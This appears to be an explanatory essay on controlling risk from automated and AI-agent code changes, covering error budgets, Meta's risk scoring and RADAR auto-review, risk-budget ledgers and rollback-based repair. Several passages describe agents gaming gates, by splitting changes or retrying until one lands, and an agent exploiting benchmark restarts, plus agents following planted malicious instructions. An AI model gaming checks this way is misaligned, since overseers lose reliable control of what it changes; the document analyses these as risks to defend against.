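A single event can also use more than the whole budget. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) gives the example of an hour in which half of all requests fail. This equals 30 minutes of complete outage, or about 70% of a 30-day budget at 99.9%, and background errors use up the rest. A six-hour complete outage would use more than eight months' budget. Halting changes afterwards can't undo such failures, so only a smaller blast radius helps.

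Roth thinks outages caused by other people should count against the budget, because everyone shares responsibility for the service and the team could often have routed around the problem. Hilton and colleagues find it harsh to penalise developers for a hardware failure, and suggest talking to the platform's owners or building a way to switch to another region. For an agent, it may help to keep two counts, one for the service's budget and one for the agent's own record. If a network failure has used up the budget, users can't tolerate much more, so the agent should be cautious whoever was at fault. But the failure isn't evidence of whether the agent makes good changes, so it shouldn't count against the agent once the service has recovered.

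### How often companies enforce the freeze

Even Google's engineers treat a freeze as a last resort. Hilton and colleagues suggest first moving a team from 5% reliability work to 50%, buying spare capacity, or appointing someone to investigate and promising to act on the findings. Tipton and Bramley discuss a policy that deliberately favours development speed. Under it, the hour-long outage doesn't stop releases if engineers find the cause and think it unlikely to recur.

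One reason for reluctance to halt changes is the backlog. After freezes for events like Black Friday, Google expects an unusually bad week as the delayed changes reach users. Agents could make this much worse. An agent that keeps proposing 200 changes a day during a freeze of 20 working days leaves 4,000 waiting, so the company should pause the agent or give it reliability work.

Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", a limited right for product managers to override a freeze when a launch can't wait. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem, which should keep the number of overrides down.

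The main survey, *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), doesn't show how often freezes happen. Of its 572 respondents, 46% used SLOs. Among those users, 90% took some action after missing a target, and 73% reported non-disciplinary internal action, which could mean a release freeze or a meeting. Only 12% reviewed their SLOs after exceeding an error budget. Another 12% had a strictest target of 100%, which leaves no error budget, so a strict policy would freeze their releases after every failed request. The survey is also old, and people who answer questions about SLOs are probably keener on them than most.

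*Engineering Error Budgets*, published by the code-hosting company GitLab, gives each team a budget of 20 minutes per 28 days, based on a target of 99.95%. A team that overspends must put reliability ahead of features, and if it overspends for three months in a row, it may face further restrictions. One team has a temporary target of 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes, so that it can concentrate on long-term work. Both a product director and a senior infrastructure manager must approve such exceptions, so separation of duties also applies to changes in the budget.

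GitLab's *Engineering* handbook page describes a "Feature Change Lock", which pauses feature work on the affected service after every incident in the top two grades of severity, however much error budget is left. Only a vice-president of engineering can approve an exception. GitLab's *Pipeline Security FCL Plan for Incident 8619* assigns one team to reliability work for five business days, so the company has at least planned such a lock. The lock stops engineers working on features, but teams are only asked to consider blocking deployments.

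There seems to be no public count of how many overspent error budgets led to a halt in changes. A company could easily produce its own if its pipeline checked the budget before each deployment and logged every override. It would also know who approved each override and whether that person was the one who wanted the launch.

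## Scoring the risk of a single change

An error budget reflects a bad change only after it has harmed users. To stop the change beforehand, a company needs a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely the change is to cause harm, or of how much harm it would cause. A team with too few reviewers can also use the score to assign them to the riskiest changes first.

### A weighted formula

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in network and IT operations, propose a score that an engineer can check by hand:

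risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage).

Novelty measures how far the change is from patterns known to be safe. Coverage measures how well the tests exercise the lines it touches. The survey gives no values for the weights, so this example assumes α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, and that each ingredient runs from 0 to 1. The example uses two changes, the one-second payment timeout and a new script that deletes old log files on 2% of the payment servers.

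| Change | Blast radius | Novelty | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-second timeout | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Log-deletion script | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

For the timeout, the sum is

0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.64.

Under the survey's rule, an agent may carry out a change only if the change complies with policy, passes checks on what must stay true (for example, that the payment service can still reach every bank), and scores no higher than a threshold that depends on the agent's autonomy level. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent could run the script alone but would need sign-off for the timeout change.

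If the weights were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead, the timeout would score 0.40 and the script 0.68, and the two decisions would swap. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides what the agent may do, so the team that wants the changes shouldn't set them.

The formula has other problems. The timeout gets a coverage of 0.90 because the tests run that line, although only against the fast simulated bank. Bilal and colleagues warn that having tests is not the same as having assurance for the lines that changed, but a coverage figure doesn't show whether a test is any good. Adding the terms also produces odd scores. A completely novel and untested change that affects nobody scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, even though its expected harm, the probability of failure times the damage, is zero.

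Some companies estimate probability and damage separately. *Learning from Change* (2026) describes a regulated firm's change-management tool, which rates the probability of failure from factors such as deployment complexity and past incidents, and the damage from factors such as how easily the service can recover. The result is a score from 0 to 100, where 33 or below is low risk and 60 or above is high. The score only informs the approvers, and at least two independent reviewers must still approve each change. The score depends on what staff write in the change ticket, so leaving out an affected service may lower it.

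### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta estimates its weights from past incidents. Its *Diff Risk Score* predicts whether a code change, or "diff", will cause a serious production incident. The company has unusually good data because its review of each serious incident records which change triggered it. Most researchers have to guess the trigger from later bug fixes.

In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of the score in one part of the company. They trained the models on 855,282 changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023. Of the test changes, 305, or about one in 600, caused incidents.

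The version then in production was a logistic regression, which is also a weighted sum but squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

P(incident) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Each x is a feature of the change, and the fitting procedure finds the weights b that best match the past incidents. The features include the number of files changed, the share of each file that changes, how complex the files are, how many people have modified them before, and whether they belong to a critical service. They also include how many changes the author has made and whether an earlier change to the same file or folder caused an incident.

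In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar model at Meta and found that an earlier incident in one of the changed files was by far the strongest predictor. The next strongest were whether the code was part of Meta's core services and how much code was involved. Changes that touch only recently created files are less risky, probably because little else depends on those files yet.

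Oddly, changes with more reviewers and better test coverage were more likely to cause incidents. Engineers probably ask for more reviewers when they sense that a change is dangerous, and the model has no direct measure of that intuition. The correlation helps the model predict incidents, but Meta didn't want developers to conclude that they should get fewer reviews. It looked for other features that predicted incidents about as well and pointed to sensible precautions.

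Logistic regression doesn't take the code itself as input, so it may flag a change that only adds comments because the file once had an incident. Abreu and colleagues tried a language model with 13 billion parameters, already trained on Meta's past code changes. They trained it further on each change's title, test plan and edited lines, followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't, so that it learned to predict that digit. A new change's score is the probability the model assigns to a 1. Before this extra training, a classifier built on the model's internal representation of each change had done worse than the logistic regression.

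| Share of changes blocked, riskiest first | Incidents the logistic model catches | Incidents the language model catches | Changes blocked per incident caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% (1.40 times as many) | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% (1.52 times) | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% (1.05 times) | 335 |

The last column is calculated from the size of the test. 5% of the changes is about 9,053, and 26.2% of the 305 incidents is 80. The language model also beat the logistic model in a second part of Meta whose code it had not trained on, catching 21.9% of incidents against 11.9% when each model blocked 5% of changes.

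These results are now out of date. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the score built on a model with 70 billion parameters.

### What each threshold costs

Even at the strictest setting, more than 99% of the changes that the score blocks are harmless. Raising the share of changes blocked from 10% to 50% blocks about 72,400 more changes and catches 141 more incidents, or one for every 514 additional changes blocked. Blocking changes at random would catch one for every 594. The model can therefore pick out a high-risk tenth and a fairly safe half, but it does only slightly better than chance on the changes in between.

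Meta sets the threshold according to how much damage an incident would do. It blocks about 5% of changes at weekends, when few engineers are available to fix problems, and about 50% at times like Black Friday. An author whose change scores above the threshold can wait, rework it, or ask for an exception.

The alternative had been a freeze on all changes, or on parts of the code that experts had listed as risky. Mockus and colleagues calculate that the experts' list would have blocked 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. Their model would have caught 60.8% while blocking the same number. During a partner event in 2024, according to Meta (2025), engineers landed over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal effect on production. (To land a change is to merge it into the shared code from which Meta releases.)

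In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta blocked only 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed and there were 52% fewer incidents. Meta's systems and staff will have changed in other ways between the two winters, so the risk score may not account for all of the improvement. But more changes would normally mean more incidents, so the result is at least encouraging.

Authors could often bypass the gate. Over three days in July 2023, the score flagged 26% of changes, but a third of those landed anyway after the author gave one of a list of accepted reasons. If the author's reason is enough to land a flagged change, the gate is closer to a warning. Separation of duties would require someone else to approve the reason.

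The score can help reviewers as well as replace them. Liu and colleagues highlight the passages to which the language model assigns the most attention. On changes that had caused real outages, the top two passages averaged 26.28% of the changed lines and included the lines at fault 53.85% of the time. This is roughly twice as good as highlighting lines at random, but a reviewer who read only those passages would miss the fault nearly half the time.

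All of these uses need only a ranking. The raw score is not a real probability, because incidents are so rare that Abreu and colleagues trained their models on one incident for every five harmless changes. Incidents were therefore about a hundred times as common in the training data as in life. If the model is otherwise accurate, the correction is

real odds = scored odds × (real odds of an incident ÷ odds in training).

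A change with a score of 50% has scored odds of 1. With a real incident rate of 0.2%, the real odds are about 1 × 0.002 ÷ 0.2 = 0.01, so the chance of an incident is about 1%. A company has to make this correction before adding up expected harm across many changes.

### How RADAR approves changes

Blocking the riskiest changes still leaves people to review all the others. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that looks for changes safe enough to land without a person's review.

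Meta built it because reviewers were falling behind. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. In a year, the lines of code in each change that people landed grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, which implies about three times as much code per developer (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents.

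RADAR begins by classifying each change according to who or what wrote it, because this determines the later checks.

| Author | Default risk threshold | AI review of each change | What the author needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | None | No | Approval of the program |
| Program that uses a language model | P20 | Yes | Approval of its configuration |
| Agent following a runbook | P20, or P50 for approved runbooks | Yes | A clean 60-day record |
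| Person | P5 | Yes | A suitable role and an on-call rotation |

A fixed program makes the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an old function name with a new one. Someone approves the program once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI review, much like standard changes. A program that uses a language model is not exempt, because its edits can vary.

The agent is RACER, Meta's tool for well-defined coding tasks. It follows preset prompts called runbooks, each for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Each runbook must qualify separately. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no incidents, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and landed a minimum number of changes. A record with no incidents is limited evidence of safety, because a runbook that caused incidents at the average rate of two per 1,000 changes would still have about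 a 55% chance of causing none in 300 changes (0.998³⁰⁰).

Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with a good record. The cap keeps a runbook from flooding the queue and limits the damage a faulty one can do before anyone notices. Meta can permanently bar a runbook that has caused an incident.

RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code, changes that need additional reviews under other rules, or changes to code within the scope of Sarbanes-Oxley audits. Auditors have usually expected a named person to approve changes in that last group, so excluding them avoids a dispute about whether approval by software counts. RADAR also excludes a person's change if someone has already rejected it. This makes it harder for an author to keep resubmitting a change until a model accepts it, although the author could perhaps publish the same edit as a new change.

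The remaining changes must meet the risk threshold. P5 means that only the safest 5% qualify, P20 the safest 20% and P50 the safest half. An agent can be allowed P50 and an engineer only P5, probably because an approved runbook does one narrow job repeatedly and has a record at that job, while an engineer might write anything. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI review instead.

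Next, a language model reviews the code and sorts each edit into categories. Formatting, comments, new tests and the removal of unused code count as safe, while logic errors, security holes and large structural changes count as risks. The model accepts a change only if every edit is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. The model rates its own confidence, so an 8 doesn't mean that it is right 80% of the time. Language models may write, score and review the same change, so their errors may be correlated.

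Approved automated changes then wait for a set period and go ahead unless someone objects. This reverses ordinary sign-off by treating silence as consent. It protects production only if people know about the change, and in the case of Google's quota tool they didn't.

When a person writes a change that passes the checks, they may land it immediately and get a human review afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter set of checks, it needs no human review. In both cases, Meta normally still uses canaries and releases the code in stages after it lands.

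### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 (62%) of them. It has handled as many as 25,000 in a day. Engineers reverted its changes at one third the rate of other changes, and its changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

These figures support the claim that Meta can find a large group of changes that rarely go wrong. They don't show that dropping human review was harmless, because RADAR selects safe changes in the first place. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 changes that pass RADAR's checks cause four incidents without human review and would have caused two with it, while 100,000 other changes cause 200. The incident rate for RADAR's changes is then one fiftieth of the rate for other changes, the same ratio Meta reports, but skipping human review has doubled the number of incidents among the changes RADAR approved.

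Selecting low-risk changes can by itself produce a large difference in incidents. In the 2023 test of the Diff Risk Score, researchers only sorted the changes after the fact, yet the riskiest half had caused about 270 incidents and the safest half about 35. RADAR selects further through its exclusions and an AI review that favours edits like formatting and comments. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

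The denominator is a smaller problem. The paper gives both rates per change that RADAR *reviewed*, but 38% of those changes did not land through it, and the paper does not say what happened to them. If none of them landed by any route, they could not have caused incidents, and the rate per landed change would be closer to one thirty-first than one fiftieth.

Meta's experts also examined every incident from a RADAR change, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would have missed them too. This finding is more relevant than the ratio, but it is a hindsight judgement by people at the company that built the system.

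Meta could answer the question with a randomised trial. It would take changes that have passed all of RADAR's checks, send a random half to human reviewers, land the other half automatically, and compare the incidents. At the rates in the invented example, even 250,000 changes in each half would produce only about five incidents with review and ten without, a difference that could easily be chance. Reverts are more common, so they would give an earlier signal. An easier option is to compare changes just on either side of the risk threshold, because their risk is nearly the same but only those on the safe side can land without human review.

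*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a trial of this kind at Meta, which randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% into two halves. One half followed the normal process. For the other, software assigned an extra reviewer and warned authors who tried to land a change without resolving the risk. Compared with the normal process, authors abandoned 13% more changes, 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold, and the time to process a change rose by only 0.45%.

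The differences in that trial can be attributed to the extra review and the warning, while RADAR's figures don't support a causal conclusion. But the trial did not report incidents, and as Paraspatki and colleagues point out, a lower final score is a model's output and not an observed reduction in risk. If nothing had changed and the riskiest 5% had caused incidents as often as in the 2023 test, each half of the trial would have contained around 70 incidents, enough to reveal a large effect.

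RADAR's other results are harder to use. After Meta relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the threshold raised the approval rate without harming safety. However, they don't report the earlier approval rate, and their incident figures cover the whole period, so readers can't check either claim.

They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. If they mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, those changes took 4.3 times as long and the cut is about 77%. If they mean that RADAR was 3.3 times as fast, the cut is about 70%. The paper's other figure, a 35% cut in the median time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, is arithmetically possible.

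### Drift, splitting and failures nobody has seen

A risk model is trained on past changes, and new changes increasingly differ from them. Abreu and colleagues warn that the model's performance may decline and that it will need retraining. Agents make this decline more likely. The logistic model, for instance, uses the number of changes an author has landed before. That number is a reasonable sign of a person's experience, but it would soon overstate the experience of an agent that lands thousands of trivial edits.

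The threshold can drift too. Mockus and colleagues set theirs by scoring three to six months of changes and finding the probability above which the desired share of them falls. If new changes all become twice as risky and the company recalculates the cutoff, P50 still lets half of them through. A percentile cutoff keeps the reviewers' workload steady but lets the risk rise. A company more worried about harm would fix the probability and accept a varying number of reviews.

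Blocking changes also removes evidence needed to retrain the model. If an author drops a blocked change, nobody learns whether it would have caused an incident, so retraining can't correct the model if the flag was a false alarm. The company could let a small random sample of blocked changes proceed in a tiny canary deployment, where a mistake would do limited damage.

Gaming is a problem even with honest authors, because the tool tells them how to lower their scores. It recommends "incremental smaller changes" to anyone with an unusually large change. This is usually good advice. But suppose the gate stops any change with more than a 1% chance of failure, and an author splits a 3.2% change into four parts of 0.8% each. Every part passes, and the chance that at least one fails is

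1 − 0.992⁴ ≈ 3.2%,

the same as before. Only a limit on the total across changes would notice. An agent could find this route without any intention to deceive, simply by trying different versions until one lands. The gate could make splitting less useful by scoring all the changes that belong to one task together.

The test plan is even easier to manipulate. In Mockus and colleagues' model, a longer plan lowers the score, and Meta's tool flags plans that are too short. An author can satisfy both by writing more words and testing nothing new. The engineers in the randomised trial whose scores fell may have made their code safer, or they may have learned how to lower the score. Hiding the reasons for a score would make gaming harder, but engineers would then have less idea what to fix and less reason to trust the warning.

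Some failures are too rare to be in the training data. A type that occurs once in a million changes has about a 43% chance of being absent from a set of 855,282, and a model would learn very little from a single example. Such a model might have rated the permissions change that brought down Cloudflare as low-risk, because the danger was in a different program. The payment timeout is a configuration change, whereas the Diff Risk Score covers code. Meta describes configuration as another large source of incidents, and its models for predicting that risk are at an earlier stage.

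The score also doesn't measure how bad an incident would be. A change with a 0.1% chance of failing 150 requests can score the same as one with a 0.1% chance of deleting the payment records. Multiplying a corrected probability by the likely damage would distinguish the two, but estimating the damage from a failure that has never happened is mostly guesswork. For irreversible actions, a fixed rule requiring human approval, like those AWS recommends, is safer than any threshold.

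## Risk budgets: charging each action before it runs

A gate that checks each change separately can't stop small risks from adding up. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows this by simulating 50 purchasing agents at one company. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate, and the company tolerates up to $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert gives all the agents reason to buy at once, every order passes its own check. The company went over its loss limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. It stayed within the limit with ten agents but reached 48 times the limit with 1,000.

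A *risk budget* limits the total. Before each action, software charges the agent the action's expected loss,

chargeᵢ = pᵢ × Lᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that action i fails and Lᵢ is the average loss if it does. The agent may act without sign-off only if

charges so far this period + pᵢ × Lᵢ ≤ B.

Unlike an error budget, a risk budget charges for a risky action even if it succeeds.

Adding up different kinds of harm requires a common unit, here the error-equivalent, which is harm as bad as one failed payment request. The payment service is allowed to fail 1,000 requests in four weeks, so the company might set B at 500 and leave the rest for failures the agent doesn't cause. Lost data and legal trouble are hard to express in failed requests, so a company might keep separate budgets for them.

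Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL* that expected losses can be added even when the failures are related. If every charge is at least as large as the action's true expected loss, the expected total loss for the period can't exceed B, although the actual total can.

### A worked ledger

Suppose the company prices three of the agent's actions like this:

| Action | Chance of failure | Loss if it fails | Charge |
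|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a payment server | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Change a configuration value | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Migrate the database schema | 3% | 20,000 | 600 |

A schema migration reorganises how the database stores its records. It costs more than the whole budget, so it always goes to a person. If the agent did nothing else, it could make 500 ÷ 20 = 25 configuration changes. A four-week ledger might look like this:

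| Event | Charge | Total so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 restarts | 60 | 60 | Agent acts alone |
| 20 configuration changes | 400 | 460 | Agent acts alone |
| Schema migration | 600 | 460 | Goes to a person |
| 2 configuration changes | 40 | 500 | Agent acts alone |
| 1 restart | 1 | 500 | Goes to a person |

If someone approves the migration, its charge doesn't come out of the agent's budget, which covers only what the agent does without approval. Mohammadi's design records these exceptions in a separate account, so auditors can see how much extra risk people accepted.

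The last row is a problem because the agent now has to wake an engineer for a restart, the safest action on the list. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues found that a budget can even increase harm for this reason. They compared versions of their software, which decides how closely to check each action in a 20-action task, with the same computing effort spent on checks. Serious harm occurred in 7.02% of tasks without a budget and 11.82% with one, because a used-up budget triggered checks on low-risk actions late in the task. The comparison puts the budget version at a slight disadvantage, since it also sent only half as many actions to people. For a given number of human approvals, the two versions did about equally well. The simulation also assumed how effective each check was.

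One remedy is to reserve part of the budget, perhaps 50 of the 500, for actions with a charge of 1 or less. A rolling 28-day window, like the one for error budgets, stops the agent from using 500 on the last day of one period and another 500 the next morning.

### Reserve, then settle

Suppose the ledger stands at 480 and two agents each want to change a configuration value. Both read the balance, see room for 20 and go ahead, which takes the total to 520. Hotels solve a similar problem by placing a hold on a guest's card before the stay. In Mohammadi's version:

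1. An agent proposes an action, and a separate pricing service sets the charge. The agent has no influence over it.
2. The ledger checks whether the charge fits within the agent's own budget, the budget of the workflow it belongs to, and the whole company's.
3. If it fits within all three, the ledger reserves the charge in all of them, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise it refuses.
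4. Afterwards the ledger settles the reservation, confirming the charge if the action ran and cancelling it if not.

The first agent's reservation now brings the total to 500, and the second agent gets a refusal before it has touched production.

A refund makes sense only for work the agent didn't do, for example if it reserved enough for ten restarts and made three. If successful actions were refunded too, the agent could make configuration changes one after another until one failed. If each change had a 2% chance of failing, that would take 50 changes on average, twice as many as the budget is meant to allow, and the failure would cause a loss of 1,000.

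An agent may also crash after making a change but before reporting it. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from faults in areas such as databases and payments, tests this situation. If the ledger cancels every reservation that has had no update for an hour, the agent gets its allowance back even though the change is live. It is safer to keep the charge until software has checked production. Each reservation also needs its own number, so that a repeated confirmation doesn't charge the agent twice.

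In the purchasing simulation, the shared ledger kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. When attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the separate checks let all of it through, while the ledger let through $459,000 however small the orders were. Mohammadi also tested a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once actual losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were reported immediately and 2.2 times when they were reported late. Halting releases after an error budget runs out can overshoot in the same way.

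The ledger improved safety but reduced useful work. It accepted only 14% of the orders in the burst, and once the budget was gone, ordinary orders had to wait for the next period. One runaway workflow could also use up the shared budget, leaving another workflow with 48% of its normal output. Giving each workflow its own smaller budget raised that to 89%.

### A cap on the worst case

An action with a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000 costs

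0.001 × 100,000 = 100,

the same as five configuration changes. The configuration changes can lose at most 5,000 between them. The other action can lose 200 times the risk budget, or as many failed requests as the SLO allows in nearly eight years. Yet the agent could take five such actions every four weeks. Over a year that makes 65, and the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999⁶⁵ ≈ 6.3%.

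The company therefore needs a second rule that caps each action's worst-case loss at some amount M, however unlikely the loss is. With M = 5,000, the action above goes to a person. If someone lowered the schema migration's estimated chance of failure from 3% to 2%, its charge would fall to 400 and fit within the budget, but its possible loss of 20,000 would still be over the cap.

Changing the formula for the charge doesn't remove the need for a cap. Mohammadi charges each purchase its *value at risk*, the amount its loss will stay below 95% of the time. This suits purchases, because nearly all of them leave some loss the company can't recover. But most production changes cause no loss, and any action that fails less than 5% of the time has a 95% value at risk of zero, so all three actions in the worked ledger would be charged nothing.

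Values at risk don't add up properly either. Two independent changes that each have a 4% chance of losing 1,000 would both be free, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so their combined value at risk is 1,000. Mohammadi mentions an alternative that avoids this problem, *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For an action with a single possible loss and a failure rate below 5%, it equals

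p × L ÷ 0.05,

or 20 times the ordinary charge. It therefore ranks such actions in the same order as before, and the rare disaster still looks like five configuration changes.

M should stay fixed however much budget is left. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, applies this principle to payments. The line between small and large payments is part of the agent's contract, so a full budget can't turn a large refund into a routine one. Chen sorts actions into seven classes. The agent may read data, add records and make small payments freely. For the other four, it must have enough budget left, or the software substitutes something safer:

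| Action the budget can't cover | What happens instead |
|---|---|
| Overwriting data | A dry run that shows the difference |
| Destroying data | A log entry describing the proposal |
| A large payment | A draft for a person to approve |
| A commitment to an outsider | A person takes over |

Chen tested the scheme with three language models proposing actions on a real database. With a low budget, the scheme prevented losses from all three, although some models proposed more actions after a refusal than others did.

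### Google's disk-erasure incident

A charge or a cap works only if the software can identify what an action will affect. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an incident in which this failed. Engineers were testing the automation that retires groups of servers, and sent two requests in a row to shut down the same small installation. The first attempt failed. On the second, the automation looked up the machines in the rack and got an empty result. It used that result to filter the machine database, which treated an empty filter as "all machines". The automation then began wiping the disks of every installation of that type in the world.

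Engineers first saw one small site go offline and moved its traffic elsewhere, as usual. When alerts arrived from everywhere else, they switched off all of the team's automation. Within an hour they had moved all the traffic to large installations, which Google managed differently and the fault had not affected. Users may have noticed slower responses. Rebuilding restored most of the capacity within three days and the last machines a month or two later.

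A risk budget could easily have allowed this. The request was for one installation that Google was about to retire anyway, so its expected loss was close to zero. To catch the error, the software would have had to calculate the expected loss from the list of machines the database returned, which a dry run shows. A fixed limit on how many machines the automation may erase in an hour would have contained the damage without any estimate of p or L.

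Google has a service for such limits, which it calls SRSly and has run since 2009. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, explain that automation sends it the name of a machine and what it intends to do, and gets back a yes or no with a reason. Their examples include:

- At most 1% of a data centre's load balancers (devices that share out incoming traffic) may go to decommissioning in an hour.
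- At most 5% of a data centre's content-delivery machines may be rebooting at once.
- A machine may reboot only if no virtual machines are running on it.
- Automation may not disturb web search if its on-call engineer recently got an alert.
- Upgrades of network switches stop if recent upgrades broke switches.

The first rule limits the rate and the second limits the blast radius at any moment. A rate limit mostly gives people more time to respond to a fault, but somebody still has to notice it. At 1% an hour, a fault that starts at midnight has reached 8% of the machines by 8 a.m.

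Automatic braking, as in the last rule, may not stop a harmful change that causes no immediate failures. In another incident that Perot and Schulman describe, a script for decommissioning old switches began to match every load balancer of one kind because the underlying data had changed. The load balancers hadn't processed the order, so they kept handling traffic and nothing appeared to be wrong. Automatic braking would have let the script continue, while the hourly limit would have stopped it after the first 1%.

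The limits can be wrong too. Google tests changes to SRSly's own configuration and releases them slowly. Engineers can override a limit, for example to install an urgent security fix faster, but overrides expire automatically.

For irreversible actions, even a low rate may be too high. Google once set up a large storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, automation treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the entire cluster. Google had live copies of the data elsewhere. A rule for erasing disks should require positive evidence that a disk is empty or that another copy exists.

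### STRATUS: acting only with an undo

If software can reverse an action, L shrinks to the harm done before the reversal plus whatever the reversal can't restore. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that diagnose and repair faults in cloud systems and may take only actions they can undo. For example, they move a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. They reject destructive actions that they can't make reversible.

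Before each repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and computes a severity score,

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights w are positive. One agent then runs up to 20 commands while the others may only read. If the severity afterwards is no higher than before, the repair stands. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 15 to 22 halfway through an upgrade and ends at 11, so the upgrade stands. In another, the agent installs a faulty version, severity reaches 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

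The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated failures. It repaired 9 of 13 (69.2%) in AIOpsLab, where the best competing agent repaired 6. In ITBench it repaired 9 of 18 (50%), against 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. They also removed parts of the system and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

| Version | Repaired, of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
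| Retries without undoing failed attempts | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

With only 13 problems, the lead of three over the best competitor could be chance. Undo makes a larger difference, plausibly because failed repairs otherwise leave the system in a worse state for the next attempt. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because in eight of the problems, restarting the affected program made the simulated fault disappear, and STRATUS exploited this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong configuration value.

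STRATUS guarantees that a repair won't leave the system worse than before, but only if the undo works perfectly and the severity score captures everything that matters. Users still experience the rise in severity from 15 to 30 before the undo reverses it, and an undo can't recall a payment that has reached the bank.

Rollback procedures can also fail. In a planned test, Google's engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred, and many services unexpectedly stopped working. Their attempt to reverse the change failed because nobody had tested the rollback procedure. They restored access within an hour by another method. A company that gives an action a small L because it is reversible should test the rollback regularly.

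### Failures with a common cause

Related failures don't change the expected total, but they make a very bad month more likely. For example, 25 configuration changes use up the budget of 500. If they fail independently, there is a 60% chance that none fails and only a 1.3% chance of losing 3,000 or more. If the agent bases all 25 on the same out-of-date page, and there is a 2% chance that the page is wrong, they all succeed or fail together. The expected loss is still 500, but there is a 2% chance of losing 25,000.

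The cap on each action's worst case doesn't help, because no single change can lose more than 1,000. The company could apply the cap to each group of changes with a common cause. With M = 5,000, the agent could make five changes based on that page and would then have to wait for the results or ask a person.

Grouping requires someone to recognise the common cause in time. In one version of Mohammadi's simulation, the event that prompts all the agents to buy also cuts the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, even though the ledger was never overdrawn. Raising the charges as soon as the event began solved the problem. Raising them a tenth of the way through the burst still left 39% of runs over the limit, and raising them a fifth of the way through was no better than doing nothing.

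Different agents seem to respond to the same prompt in the same way. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 records of agents working on public benchmarks. When different agents encountered the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% took the same kind of outside action. Agreement may be lower for ordinary events, because attackers write these instructions to be persuasive, but the budget has to cover planted instructions too.

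### Uncertain estimates

A risk score can supply p once the company has corrected it to a real probability, but that probability may still be wrong. If configuration changes fail 4% of the time instead of the estimated 2%, the ledger still allows 25 of them, and the expected loss is 1,000.

Overestimating an action's charge is safer than underestimating it. In Mohammadi's simulation, halving the correct charges put 32% of runs over the limit, with no warning in the ledger. Quadrupling them cut the value of completed purchases to 5% of what the agents proposed. That is expensive, but the company would notice immediately and could correct the charges.

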